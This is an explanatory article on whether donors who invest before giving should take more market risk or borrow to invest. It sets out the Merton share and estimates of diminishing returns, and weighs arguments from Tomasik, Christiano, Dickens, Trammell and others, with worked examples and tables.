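# Whether altruists should take more investment risk and use leverage

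## The basic argument and the finance behind it

Some people who plan to give money to charity invest it first, perhaps because they want years to choose a charity or because the one they want does not exist yet. Like any other saver, they can hold safe assets such as short-term government debt, which pay little and almost never lose money, or buy stocks, which have paid more on average but have at times lost half their value. They can also use leverage, which means borrowing to invest more than they own. At 2:1 leverage, a donor holds $2 of assets for each $1 of her own.

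Ordinary financial advice is that most people shouldn't borrow to buy stocks. Since the early 2010s, several writers in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, have argued that donors should take more risk than this advice allows because of how they plan to use the money.

### Utility, risk and the Merton share

Economists describe an attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a number to how much good each amount of money does for its owner's purposes. The curve usually flattens as money grows, and relative risk aversion, written η (eta), measures how fast. At η = 0 the curve is straight, so the millionth dollar does as much good as the first. At η = 1 utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of money adds the same amount of good. The value of one more dollar is proportional to wealth raised to the power −η,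 so doubling someone's money halves the value of the next dollar when η is 1 and quarters it when η is 2.

*Leverage* (2025) reports that, in the experience of the investment firm Elm Wealth, most affluent investors have an η between 2 and 3. An investor with an η of 2 would accept a coin flip that might cost her a fifth of her wealth only if winning raised it by at least a third. With an η of 3, she would need a gain of about half.

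Investments carry both market risk and idiosyncratic risk. Most investments share market risk, so spreading money across many of them cannot remove it. Idiosyncratic risk is specific to one company or project, and it has little effect on an investor who holds hundreds of companies. A startup founder carries a great deal of idiosyncratic risk, while someone who borrows to buy an index fund takes on almost entirely market risk.

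How much of a portfolio should go into the risky asset? Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson answered in companion papers in 1969, and the usual name for the answer is the Merton share (some writers on giving call it the Samuelson share):

share in the risky asset = (μ − r) / (η × σ²)

- μ is the expected yearly return on the risky asset; a higher μ raises the share.
- r is the safe interest rate, or the loan rate once the investor borrows; a higher r lowers the share.
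- σ² is the variance of the return, the square of its volatility σ; wilder swings lower the share.
- η is relative risk aversion; doubling it halves the share.

An investor with a fraction k of her money in stocks earns k(μ − r) a year more than the safe rate on average, but the risk is as bad for her as losing ½ηk²σ² of return a year. The gain is proportional to k and the loss to k², so beyond some fraction, the Merton share, adding more stock makes her worse off. A Merton share above 1 means borrowing to buy stocks.

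If stocks have an expected return of 10% a year with 15% volatility, safe assets pay 4%, and η is 2, the share is 0.06 / (2 × 0.0225), or 1.33, and the investor should borrow an amount equal to a third of her wealth. But brokers charge more than the safe rate. Elm Wealth calculates that with a loan at 5.5%, the share drops to 1.0, so she should not borrow. If η is 1 and the loan rate is still 5.5%, the share rises to 2.0. As η approaches zero, the share under the formula grows without limit, so the investor should borrow as much as anyone will lend her.

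The result assumes, among other things, a constant η, prices that move without sudden jumps, and an investor who rebalances continuously (Elm Wealth, *Merton Share Derivations*, 2024), so it is only a rule of thumb. Donors face the same μ, r and σ as other savers, so under this rule they should borrow more than others only if their η differs.

### Why a donor's η might be low

Carl Shulman set out the basic argument in *Salary or startup?* (2012), written for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. His example is Sam, a Google engineer who wonders whether to leave and found a company. If Sam wants the money for himself, his salary already buys the things he values most, and a tenth Ferrari would add very little. If he wants to donate it, the tenth vaccine he funds protects another child just as the first did, so he can value a $1,000 donation about as much as a 1 in 10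 chance of donating $10,000. Shulman adds that this holds only while Sam's donations are small relative to the cause, because larger ones would use up its best opportunities.

The size of the prize matters more for Sam than the condition. The economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward followed thousands of American startups that had taken venture capital. The founders' shares ended up worth less than $1 million in two thirds of these startups, but the average founding team made $9.2 million because a few teams made fortunes. Hall and Woodward then calculated the guaranteed payment that people with different levels of risk aversion would value as much as that gamble.

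| η | Value of the next dollar after money doubles | Sure payment worth as much as the startup gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | $9.2 million |
| 1 | one half | $2.0 million |
| 2 | one quarter | $0.9 million |
| 3 | one eighth | $0.6 million |

A founder with an η of 2 who wants the money for himself should value his chances at a tenth of their average payoff of $9.2 million. If he will give it all away, and his giving does not run into diminishing returns, he should value them at the full average. Sam can combine the two attitudes by pledging half of any proceeds above $10 million. He would hardly have enjoyed that money himself, and the expected gain to the people he helps is very large.

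Brian Tomasik carried the thought from careers to portfolios. Sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, Tomasik (2013) argued, even if the donor does not feel ten times as pleased. Altruists should therefore be willing to hold investments with more market risk than most people want, provided those investments really do pay more. Paul Christiano opened an essay on the same question with what he called his "knee-jerk response": twice the money does twice the good, and any one investor is tiny beside a world full of philanthropists. On this view a donor's second million saves about as many lives as her first. (Christiano went on to argue that the response is too quick.)

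The argument can hold even if the cause itself has diminishing returns. In a 2020 example from Michael Dickens, a donor has $1 million and her cause already has $1 billion. The good the cause does is logarithmic in its funding, so η for the cause as a whole is 1. Her first million adds ln(1.001), or about 0.0009995 units of good, and a second million would add about 0.0009985, which is only a tenth of one percent less.

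If the donor is then offered an even chance of $2 million or nothing, she should want about $999,500 in exchange for it, almost the full average of $1 million. Someone who has $100,000 and wants the money for herself should accept about $358,000, even though her utility is also logarithmic. The amounts differ because the donor starts so much further along the curve that it is nearly straight over the next $2 million.

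The result is nearly the same for a smaller cause. If others give $10 million and the good done rises only with the square root of total funding, the value of one more dollar falls by less than 5% as a donor's own gift grows from nothing to $1 million. Both calculations assume that the other funding stays fixed as hers changes.

Tomasik's 2013 essay recognizes limits to the argument. It says donors should be cautious with small new charities that have only a few funders, because the first donations determine whether the project exists at all, and a windfall of millions would arrive faster than the staff could use it. He also thought that each dollar of a very large fortune would do less good. It had taken him years to find a few excellent charities with budgets of around $1 million, and he guessed that $1 billion would be worth at most 300 to 500 times as much to him as $1 million. If value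 follows a fixed power of money, that corresponds to an η of about 0.10 to 0.17, which is much closer to linear than to logarithmic.

The argument suffered its worst setback in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he wanted to be close to risk-neutral because he planned to give his fortune away. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had interviewed him that April and written in the episode notes that someone offered either $1 billion to donate or a 10% chance of $15 billion should take the gamble. Wiblin (2022) withdrew this advice in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. In the fields Bankman-Fried cared about most, $15 billion would multiply total resources between two and five times, and the last grants would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. Wiblin therefore leaned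 towards the sure $1 billion. He would still take a 10% chance of $15 million over a sure $1 million, because $15 million spread over some years would add less than 1% to the resources of the fields he would fund.

With logarithmic utility, the gamble at those odds is better than the sure sum only if other donors already supply more than roughly 11.5 times that sum, which is $11.5 million in the small version and $11.5 billion in the large one. Few people who save to give have anywhere near as much money as the large version involves.

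### What borrowing does to the outcomes

If a donor accepts this argument and borrows enough to double their investment, they can expect twice the gains and twice the losses, before interest, over a single short period. This doesn't hold over many periods, for reasons Tomasik explained in an essay on leverage from about 2015 on his website, Reducing Suffering.

Suppose $100 is invested in a fund that goes up or down by 10% in each of two periods, with even odds. The four equally likely results are $121, $99, $99 and $81. The mean is $100 and the median is $99. With 2:1 leverage and no interest to pay, the moves become 20% and the results are $144, $96, $96 and $64. The mean is still $100, but the median falls to $96. Doubling the leverage quadruples the gap between the mean and the median, because the gap depends on the variance. This happens with real funds too. Between December 2008 and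 the end of April 2009, one index gained 2%, while a fund that aimed to deliver twice the index's daily return lost 6%.

For longer periods Tomasik used the standard model of stock prices, in which returns vary randomly around a steady trend. An investor starts with V₀ and keeps her leverage at c (so c = 2 for 2:1) for t years:

mean wealth = V₀ × exp[(r + c(μ − r))t]

median wealth = V₀ × exp[(r + c(μ − r))t − c²σ²t/2]

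Leverage raises the mean whenever the expected return on stocks exceeds the loan's interest rate. The median grows more slowly than the mean, and the gap between their growth rates increases with the square of the leverage ratio, c. Tomasik assumed a return of 5.4%, a loan at 3%, volatility of 22% and 15 years. Without leverage, $100 grows to a mean of $225 and a median of $156. With 2:1 leverage, the mean is $322 and the median is $75. Borrowing therefore multiplies the mean by 1.43 and the median by about 0.48, leaving the typical borrower with less than she started with. In this model, a borrower beats an investor who did not borrow only about one time in five, and the high mean comes from a small number of very large gains.

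Tomasik later noted that these inputs were too pessimistic about leverage. Volatility is usually below 22%, and for much of the 2010s his preferred broker, Interactive Brokers, lent at only a little over 1%. These corrections matter a lot because 2:1 leverage raises the median outcome whenever the return exceeds the loan rate by more than 1.5 times the variance. Conditions have since changed. In late 2025, Elm Wealth expected global stocks to beat safe assets by just under 3 points a year, with volatility of around 18%, while the cheapest ordinary margin loans (loans from a broker against the investor's holdings) cost 1.5 to 2 points more than Treasury bills.

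| Inputs, over 15 years | Return minus loan rate | Volatility | Mean multiplied by | Median multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik's original | 2.4 points | 22% | 1.43 | 0.48 |
| 1% loan, calmer markets | 4.4 points | 16% | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Elm Wealth's estimates, cheapest loan | 1.5 points | 18% | 1.25 | 0.60 |

The largest discount brokers charge more than 5 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate for standard margin loans. Elm Wealth's figures imply that borrowing at those rates lowers even the expected return.

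The formulas also leave out bankruptcy, because in them the investor rebalances at every instant. Real markets can jump, as on Black Monday in October 1987, when American stocks fell by about 23% in a day. That would have almost wiped out an account at 4:1. So Tomasik also ran a simulation with crashes, taxes and spells of unemployment. His investor saved about $30,000 a year, borrowed at a little under 2:1, and kept a separate emergency fund of $100,000 without leverage. Over 1,000 runs, borrowing raised mean wealth by 17.6% and lowered the median by 13.6%. When he scored the results by the square root of wealth, which corresponds to an η of 0.5, investing with and without borrowing scored equally well.

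In this model, whether a donor should look at the mean or the median depends on η. A donor with an η of 0 cares only about the mean, while one whose utility is logarithmic in her own wealth should rank portfolios exactly by their medians. The $1 million donor to a $1 billion cause is very close to the first case, so long as her investment returns are independent of other donors' returns.

Dickens thinks the case for borrowing still holds with that proviso, and suggests leverage of 2:1 to 3:1 or perhaps much more. Philip Trammell (2023) argues in *Against much financial risk tolerance* that donors should invest with roughly ordinary caution. Others favor a different approach called mission hedging, in which donors pick the assets that pay most when their cause most needs the money.

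## Whether other donors' money rises and falls with yours

Dickens's donor with $1 million could treat every dollar as worth nearly the same because the other $1 billion in her cause stayed the same whatever happened to her own investments. But real donors mostly own the same kinds of assets. If her stocks fall by a third, other donors' stocks have probably fallen too, so her cause is short of money at the same time she is.

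### Christiano's objection to his own first thought

Christiano raised this problem in 2013, in the essay that opens with his knee-jerk case for ignoring risk. His impression was that a person who becomes 50% richer gives about 50% more. So if the average investor does 10% better, any cause should have about 10% more money, however many donors it has.

A particular donor's portfolio might still move differently from the average. Christiano thought markets tend to remove such differences. If two investors' portfolios earn the same average return but don't move in step, each investor can reduce her risk without lowering her average return by swapping half of her holdings for half of the other's. Once everyone has made trades like this, they all own slices of roughly the same portfolio, and a donor who loses 10% in a bad year can expect other donors to have lost about 10% as well. She therefore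 faces the diminishing returns of the whole cause, even if she funds only a small part of it.

Trammell makes the same point with the example of a billionaire who is saving for himself and whose ideal portfolio is 60% stocks and 40% bonds. The billionaire splits his $1 billion among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them choose 60/40, the last one shouldn't put her $1 million entirely in stocks just because it is a thousandth of the total.

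Giving falls in crashes. Tomasik cites figures from *Lifecycle Investing*, a 2010 book by Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff: in 2008–2009, gifts to Yale fell by 28% while the market fell by 38%, and individual gifts to MIT fell by 32%. He imagines a charity that prevents one unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar after that. One more dollar prevents 0.9 units if the charity's budget is $110 million, but a full unit if a crash cuts the budget to $90 million, even though no small donor could have moved the budget past $100 million alone. Tomasik doubts that the effect is large, because he thinks extra money loses value much more slowly for a charity than for a person.

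Yale and MIT have rich alumni who own a lot of stock, so the link is probably strongest for them. In *Charitable donations are more responsive to stock market booms than busts*, List and Peysakhovich (2011) found that total American individual giving between 1968 and 2007 responded more to rises in the S&P 500 than to falls. Giving may therefore fall less in a crash than its growth in good years would suggest.

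Donations are also only part of the money that matters to a cause. For a donor to malaria prevention, Trammell also counts government health budgets and what poor families can spend on themselves, and he expects both to be higher after decades of good stock returns. The correlation is weaker from one year to the next, because subsistence farming supplies about half the calories in rural Africa and harvests don't rise and fall with the S&P 500. The resources behind global health may therefore have little exposure to stocks in the short run, while a cause that depends on a few technology founders is heavily exposed.

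### The rule for a small donor

A small donor should weight each outcome by how much good one more dollar would do in it. Because her gift barely changes total funding, the good it does is approximately

expected good = E[U′(X) × w]

- w is her own money in each outcome.
- X is the cause's total funding in that outcome, from everyone.
- U′(X) is the value of one more dollar at that level of funding, which is 1/X with logarithmic utility.
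- E is the average over outcomes.

Suppose stocks either gain 30% or lose 20%, with equal probability, and cash returns nothing. Utility is logarithmic and total funding starts at 1. The donor's choice then depends on how much other donors have in stocks.

| Others' money in stocks | Total funding after a rise | Total funding after a fall | Good done per $1 put in stocks | Good done per $1 kept in cash |
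|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 83% | 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

If the others hold five sixths (about 83%) of their money in stocks, one more dollar is worth 0.8 after a rise and 1.2 after a fall. The 30-cent gain and the 20-cent loss are then both worth 0.24, so the donor is indifferent between stocks and cash, even though stocks return 5% more on average. She should buy stocks if the others hold less than 83% in them and keep cash if they hold more. This threshold is about 41% when η is 2 and 167%, which requires borrowing, when η is 0.5.

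A single donor who owned all the money would also choose five sixths. This qualifies Trammell's example slightly, because when the other 999 managers have already chosen the ideal mix, the last one loses almost nothing by departing from it, and the harm comes when many managers reason the same way.

For small price movements, the rule becomes a condition for adding any asset to the portfolio:

μ − r > η × ρ × σ × σₓ

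Here σ is the asset's volatility, σₓ is the volatility of the cause's total funding, and ρ is the correlation between the asset and that funding. If everyone chooses only between stocks and cash, a small donor should add stocks until they make up the Merton share of the collective portfolio, which is all the money held by donors with the same aims.

Christiano suspected that other donors invest about as cautiously as everyone else, and he thought most causes warrant more risk than that. If so, a small donor should put everything in fairly risky assets, since other people already own the bonds. Trammell reads the investment reports of large American foundations as showing that they hold around 70% in public and private equity, 10% in cash and bonds, and 20% in alternatives that behave like a mixture of the two. He expects donors in effective altruism to carry more risk than that because so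 much of their money comes from people who founded technology companies. If these donors collectively carry even slightly too much risk, then under the rule a small donor should invest as cautiously as possible.

Christiano and Trammell apply the same rule but reach opposite advice, partly because they also disagree about η. It is hard to find out how other donors' money is invested. In 2020 Dickens thought that most of the money supporting his values was in one foundation, Good Ventures, and he didn't know how it was invested. But a mistake near the threshold does little harm. In the example, when everyone else is entirely in stocks, a dollar in stocks does only about 1% less good than a dollar in cash.

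Trammell adds that the advice assumes other donors don't react. If a large foundation sees small donors selling stocks and buys more to restore its preferred mix, the collective portfolio ends up where it started. Dickens concludes that donors with the same aims should talk to each other. If one owns US stocks and another is betting against them, one of the donors is making a mistake.

### Startups and other concentrated holdings

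The small donor's original argument does work for an investment whose success is unrelated to the rest of the cause's funding. ρ is then zero, and any expected return above the safe rate is enough to justify the risk. Trammell's example is a coin flip with a slightly positive expected return that only one person can take. A donor who supplies a tiny fraction of her cause's money should stake everything she plans to give on it.

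Most investments like this don't stay private for long, because other investors buy them and spread the risk. Startups are the main exception. A founder can't easily sell most of her shares, since buyers will worry that she knows something bad about the company or will work less hard once she has sold. She therefore bears the company's idiosyncratic risk herself, and founding a company has to pay extra to compensate. A donor can collect that extra pay without minding the risk much, so Shulman's case for Sam's startup still holds.

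Donors who work at startups should also spread out among them. Tomasik considers two altruists choosing where to work, when each startup has a 3% chance of paying an altruist $10 million. If they join different startups, the chance that at least one of them gets the money is nearly 6%, compared with 3% if they join the same one. Splitting up is therefore better if money beyond the first $10 million does much less good.

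But startups carry market risk too, probably more than ordinary stocks do. (Some estimates for private equity are lower than for public stocks, possibly because the funds misreport their values.) Trammell therefore concludes, as earlier writers had not, that the more founders follow the advice to take risks, the more cautious other donors should be. Suppose the ideal collective portfolio would be 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and startups have twice the market risk of stocks. A mix of 30% startups and 70% bonds then has the same market risk as the ideal. Since startups also offer extra return for risk that donors can ignore, the best mix has somewhat more than 30% in startups, and everyone without a startup should hold only bonds.

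Donors also can't ignore a company's idiosyncratic risk if that company supplies much of their cause's money. If half of a cause's funding comes from one company and the company fails, the value of one more dollar doubles under logarithmic utility. The other donors should therefore look for assets that do well when that company does badly. The same problem arises when donors' wealth is tied to AI companies.

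Dickens argues more generally against keeping most of one's money in a single asset. He calculated that from 1960 to 2015, the volatility of individual US stocks averaged 40% a year for large companies and 27% for the very largest, compared with about 16% historically for the whole market. The average stock has the same expected return as the market, so a donor who wants that much risk would do better to borrow and buy a diversified fund.

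Selling usually means paying capital gains tax. Dickens estimates from past returns that a seller who moves into a global portfolio of stocks, bonds and real assets at 1.6:1 leverage needs about four years to make up for a 15% tax and eleven years for a 33% tax. Donors can avoid the tax by giving the shares away directly. Dickens would keep an asset that hardly any other donor can own, such as a stake in a private company, provided it isn't too large a part of the collective portfolio.

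### The losses of 2022

In April 2022, Dickens estimated that the effective altruism community had around $30 billion in concentrated investments, and guessed that diversifying them could add $500 million or more a year in donations. The community's largest donors made their money in a few related businesses. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, co-founded Facebook (now Meta) and the software company Asana. Bankman-Fried's fortune was in cryptocurrency. In 2022, FTX collapsed, cryptocurrency prices crashed, Meta and Asana each lost most of their value, and stock markets fell.

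A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023 for misusing FTX customers' money. That was wrong however much investment risk donors should take, and it is poor evidence about how much stock they should own. The losses at Meta and Asana involved no fraud and happened in the same year that FTX collapsed. Trammell argues that the timing was not entirely a coincidence, because technology companies and startups tend to fall furthest when the whole market falls. An endowment in safe assets would have kept its value and could have paid for projects after other funding had disappeared, when each dollar did more good.

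Safe assets here have to mean cash or short-term debt, since US Treasury bonds as a whole lost about 13% in 2022. One terrible year doesn't prove the donors chose badly. Meta's shares almost tripled in 2023, and Moskovitz would have had far less to give away if he had moved into cash in Facebook's early years.

### How much return to give up for a lower correlation

Donors who want to invest differently from other donors usually have to accept a lower return or higher costs. Dickens built a model to find out how much they should accept. In the model, one donor controls 1% of the donors' combined portfolio, and the others hold global stocks. Her utility is logarithmic, so she tries to maximize the compound growth rate of the combined portfolio. She can borrow at the safe rate, which is zero after inflation, and can short assets (bet on their price falling) for free.

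If Dickens puts no limit on her shorting, her best allocation is absurd. She shorts global stocks worth more than 400 times her own money to offset the others' holdings in the collective portfolio, and goes bankrupt. So he caps her portfolio's volatility at 20% a year. The table compares her best allocation with that of someone who has the same options but cares only about her own money. Negative numbers are short positions.

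| Asset | Return after inflation | Volatility | Correlation with global stocks | Donor's allocation | Self-interested allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global stocks | 3% | 16% | 1.0 | −76% | −36% |
| Cheap stocks and recent winners | 6% | 16% | 0.8 | 92% | 82% |
| A similar strategy that also follows market trends | 6% | 13% | 0.5 | 77% | 71% |
| Managed futures (bets that price trends in many markets will continue) | 3% | 15% | 0.0 | 57% | 52% |

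The donor's portfolio returns 8.9% a year and has a correlation of 0.23 with global stocks, while the self-interested investor's returns 9.2% and has a correlation of 0.47. The donor gives up about a third of a percentage point of return to halve the correlation. Dickens found that lowering the correlation by 0.1 is worth 0.2 to 0.3 points of return. If η is 1 and both the asset and the cause's funding have a volatility of 16%, the condition for adding an asset gives a similar figure of 0.1 × 0.16 × 0.16, or 0.26 points.

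Dickens had found the theoretical argument that altruists should hold only uncorrelated investments fairly convincing. Because of the model, he came to think they should seek both uncorrelated investments and higher returns, but give priority to higher returns.

That ranking depends on his assumption that the other donors own an asset with a poor return for its risk. When he assumes instead that they already hold the third asset in the table, with the best amount of leverage, the donor should short it and diversify. The high returns also come from his belief that simple stock-picking rules will beat the market by 3 percentage points a year, which is a bold forecast for strategies that anyone can copy. If he removes that advantage (and cuts the return on managed futures to match), the short position disappears and the donor puts 20% of her money in global stocks. Realistic charges for borrowing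 and shorting halve the original short position, to 38%.

### Whether future donations are more like bonds or stocks

Much of the money a cause will ever receive may come from people who haven't earned it yet or haven't heard of the cause. Dickens treats these future donations as an asset that current donors already own, and concludes that they should borrow more now. He takes the idea from Ayres and Nalebuff, who advise young workers to borrow to buy stocks because their future wages resemble a large holding of bonds.

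Suppose someone has saved $10,000 and will save another $90,000 in present value. If her Merton share is 0.6, she should have $60,000 of the total in stocks. She has only $10,000 now, so she would have to borrow $50,000, a leverage ratio of 6:1. Ayres and Nalebuff stop at 2:1 for practical reasons. Likewise, if a cause's only funder has $10 million and expects $20 million more to arrive, Dickens would have him triple the risk on what he holds today.

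Trammell replies that future donations are unlike a bond, because causes go in and out of fashion and people, especially technology founders, have less to give when markets are down. If future gifts behave more like stocks, the larger they are, the more of today's money should be in bonds.

The mathematics comes from *Optimal Investment Strategies for University Endowment Funds* (Merton 1993). In Merton's example, a university has a $400 million endowment and expects future income, such as gifts, worth another $200 million. It wants 60% of the combined $600 million, or $360 million, in stocks. If the future income behaves like cash, the endowment should hold all $360 million in stocks. If the income behaves like stocks, it already gives the university $200 million of stock exposure, so the endowment should hold only $160 million in stocks. Merton also advises a school whose gifts come largely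 from entrepreneurs to keep less of its endowment in venture capital and technology companies.

For the saver with $10,000 now and $90,000 to come, the same method gives very different answers depending on how much the future money rises and falls with the saver's investments.

| Part of the future money that behaves like stocks | Stock exposure she already has | Stocks to hold now |
|---|---|---|
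| None | $0 | $60,000 (6:1 leverage) |
| Half | $45,000 | $15,000 (1.5:1 leverage) |
| Two thirds | $60,000 | none |
| All | $90,000 | short $30,000 |

Borrowing to invest makes sense only if less than about 56% of other donors' future money behaves like stocks. Gifts to Yale fell about three quarters as far as the market in 2008–2009, and at that rate a donor should hold no stocks. But giving can recover, so the value of all future gifts may fall much less than one year's gifts, and the true figure could be well below three quarters.

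The risk that a cause will lose its appeal is harder to fit into this calculation, because it may be unrelated to stock prices. Trammell thinks donors should still be cautious, since future gifts make up so much of the cause's expected funding and current donors need to be able to cover the most important projects if that money never comes. The shortfall would matter less if donors left because the cause turned out to be a mistake. Dickens himself allowed that donors who are unsure about future funding may want to take less risk.

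## How fast giving runs into diminishing returns, and how much leverage follows

Donors with the same aims should invest their combined money roughly as a single owner would, so they need an estimate of η for the whole cause. Published estimates run from almost 0 to 24. Under the Merton formula, the lowest estimates imply borrowing almost without limit, while the highest imply keeping most of the money in cash.

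### Estimates for particular causes

Dickens made several rough estimates in 2020. For cash transfers, he imagined GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to very poor people, giving to the world's poorest person until she has as much as the second poorest, then to both until they match the third, and so on. The poorest person and the millionth poorest have almost the same amount of money, so the charity could give away far more money before its next dollar did much less good. η is therefore close to 0 for donors with less than a few hundred billion dollars.

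The best health programs do more good per dollar than cash, but they have less room to grow. Dickens supposed that they are now m times as good as cash and get worse as spending rises, until they are only as good as cash. If the value of a dollar follows a fixed power of total spending, then

η = ln(m) / ln((S + R) / S)

- S is the money already spent well on such programs; a higher S raises η.
- R is the further money they can absorb before they are no better than cash; a higher R lowers η.

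Dickens set m at 10 and tried several values for the other two.

| Spent well so far (S) | Room left (R) | η |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 24 |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 3.3 |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | about 1 |

He called these inputs made up and rejected the η of 24, which would mean that the 100-billionth dollar did 10²⁴ times as much good as the trillionth. He guessed that the best programs have an η only slightly above that of cash.

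For research, including work on existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival), Dickens used an η of 1, based on Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument that research has logarithmic returns. Part of the evidence is the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while spending on science grows exponentially.

In 2021, Alexander Berger and Peter Favaloro of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that advises Good Ventures, estimated η more carefully. They fitted a curve to projections by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective health charities, and got 0.375. At that value, doubling spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 23%. They said they wouldn't want to defend GiveWell's projections independently.

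### Whether the rest of the world stays the same

Trammell thinks 0.375 is too low to use for choosing investments. It measures how quickly GiveWell's opportunities would get worse if donors spent more on them and nothing else changed. It leaves out government and household budgets, which he expects to grow along with stocks in the long run. He would start instead from the η of ordinary households, which most studies put well above 1. A donor who supports a fixed group of poor households should take about as much risk as those households would take for themselves.

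One commenter replied that donors don't support a fixed group, because with more money they can help more people. Trammell had already accepted a version of this point and considers it the best argument for taking more risk. Suppose η within each cause is 2, and existing funding rises in equal steps from the most neglected cause to the least. A donor fills up the most neglected causes first. If her budget doubles, she spends part of the extra money on causes she didn't fund before, so the funding level in the causes she supports rises by only 41%. The value of her next dollar halves instead of falling to a quarter, which makes her overall η 1.

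This result also assumes that other funders' budgets stay the same. If they double along with the donor's, funding doubles in every cause, and η goes back to 2. So a donor can count on the benefit of switching causes only to the extent that other funders' money doesn't rise and fall with the market.

An Open Philanthropy staff member argued in reply to Trammell that much of it doesn't from one year to the next. It probably does over decades, but donors will have spent most of today's money by then. An endowment that earns 7% a year and spends 7% a year has spent about three quarters of its original assets after 20 years, so Trammell's advice might apply to the remaining quarter.

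The staff member also pointed out that the same effect lowers η within a single cause. Even if every cash recipient has an η of 1, a charity's overall η may be far below 1, because it can start in a very poor region that is cheap to reach and then add others. Malaria programs can likewise expand from one region to the next. He doubted that any correction could raise η from 0.375 to above 1.

Trammell knew of no good estimate of how closely the cost of saving a life follows the stock market, and such an estimate would do the most to settle the matter. For health spending over the next decade or so, η seems more likely to be below 1 than above it. The case for a low η is much weaker in a small field that depends on a few technology fortunes.

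### Logarithmic utility as a default

Many writers on giving assume an η of 1 when they have no better number. Trammell rejects three arguments for doing so.

John Kelly showed in 1956 that someone who bets as if her utility were logarithmic will almost certainly end up richer in the long run than someone who follows any other fixed rule. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets pay even money, Kelly's rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth on heads at every toss. Over ten tosses, this turns $100 into $148 on average. Staking everything each time gives an average of $619, but a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

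The Kelly bettor almost always ends up ahead, but a donor whose η is 0 should still stake everything, because she cares only about the average. A donor with an η of 2 should stake only about 10%, because the bad runs hurt her more than the extra gains help. Kelly's result is about who will probably have more money, and it doesn't measure how much good the money does. The economist Paul Samuelson made this point repeatedly, including in a 1979 paper written in words of one syllable.

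The argument from research is also incomplete. Cotton-Barratt's theory assumes that a problem is as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million to solve as between $10 million and $100 million, and so on. Trammell says this assumes the conclusion. Even if the number of discoveries grows logarithmically with spending, the good they do may not be proportional to their number, since a second vaccine for a disease usually adds less than the first.

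He offers a simple model of existential risk in which η rises with spending. Each extra unit of spending pays for another safeguard, which cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. In this model, η equals the natural logarithm of the factor by which spending has already reduced the risk. It is 0.7 once donors have halved the risk and 2.3 once they have cut it by 90%, so the field should invest more cautiously as it reduces the risk.

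Christiano argues for an η of 1. He says a donor's long-run influence depends on her share of the world's wealth, and that to maximize her average share she should invest roughly as if her utility were logarithmic. Trammell replies that influence isn't proportional to wealth if people can bargain. He imagines a future in which altruists who want to fill the universe with happy minds own 80% of everything, and a billionaire who wants monuments to himself owns the rest. They could agree to fill the universe with simulations of the billionaire being happy, which would give both sides nearly everything they want. The altruists would gain little from owning the last 20%, so they should be more cautious than a logarithmic investor.

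Given these objections, 1 may still be a good guess, but a donor needs evidence about her own cause before she relies on it.

### From η to a portfolio

Donors who agree about η can still get very different portfolios from the Merton formula if they disagree about returns. *Effective Altruism Investing Strategies* (Irlam 2017) uses American stock returns from 1970 to 2016. The table compares Irlam's inputs with others and assumes donors can borrow at the safe rate.

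| Inputs | Return above the safe rate | Volatility | Share at η = 0.375 | Share at η = 1 | Share at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens, diversified global portfolio | 4.5 points | 12% | 900% | 340% | 170% |
| Trammell | 5 points | 14% | 680% | 255% | 128% |
| Irlam | 6.2 points | 16.8% | 640% | 240% | 120% |
| Elm Wealth, late 2025 | about 3 points | 18% | 250% | 90% | 45% |
| Tomasik | 2.4 points | 22% | 130% | 50% | 25% |

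Dickens gets 3.4:1, though dividing his inputs directly gives 3.1:1, because he first converted his yearly figures to fit a formula for continuously compounded returns. He replaced the 4.5% return with its logarithm, 4.4%, and the variance of 0.0144 with the variance of the logarithm of returns, 0.0131. The smaller variance raises the ratio by more than the smaller return lowers it. Irlam makes the same conversion.

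Irlam recommends about 300% in stocks, even with an η of 2. He estimates that only 10% to 40% of a typical cause's funding moves with the donor's investments. In his main example, other people give $100,000 a year whatever the markets do, so the cause keeps most of its money even if the donor loses hers. Irlam calculated the guaranteed yearly donation that would be worth as much as each strategy to a 25-year-old who starts with $200,000. That donation is $12,875 for 100% in stocks, $37,829 for 300%, and $30,728 for 400%.

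Those gains depend on very cheap loans. Irlam's borrower pays −1.7% a year after inflation. If she paid 1%, the share for a cause without outside funding would fall from 120% to 67%. Other donors' gifts also vary, and the more they follow the market, the further the share falls from 300% towards the share for a cause without outside funding.

The benefit of borrowing also shrinks quickly as η rises. Suppose stocks compound at 5% a year above the safe rate with a volatility of 16%, and loans cost no more than the safe rate. At an η of 1, the best leverage is 2.45:1, which is worth as much as an extra 2.7 percentage points of guaranteed return a year. At an η of 1.5, the best leverage is 1.63:1, worth 0.8 points, and at 2 it is 1.22:1, worth only 0.14 points.

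Loan costs can easily erase the smaller of these gains. Under Elm Wealth's 2025 forecast, the cheapest ordinary margin loan takes up about half of the extra return on stocks. A donor should then borrow only if her η is below roughly 0.46. Even at the Open Philanthropy estimate of 0.375, she should hold only about 125% in stocks, which requires a small loan.

### Why most people hold so few stocks

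Trammell's inputs also lead to a well-known puzzle. A common rule of thumb for individual savers is to keep 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, but under the Merton formula this portfolio makes sense only for someone with an η of about 4.25.

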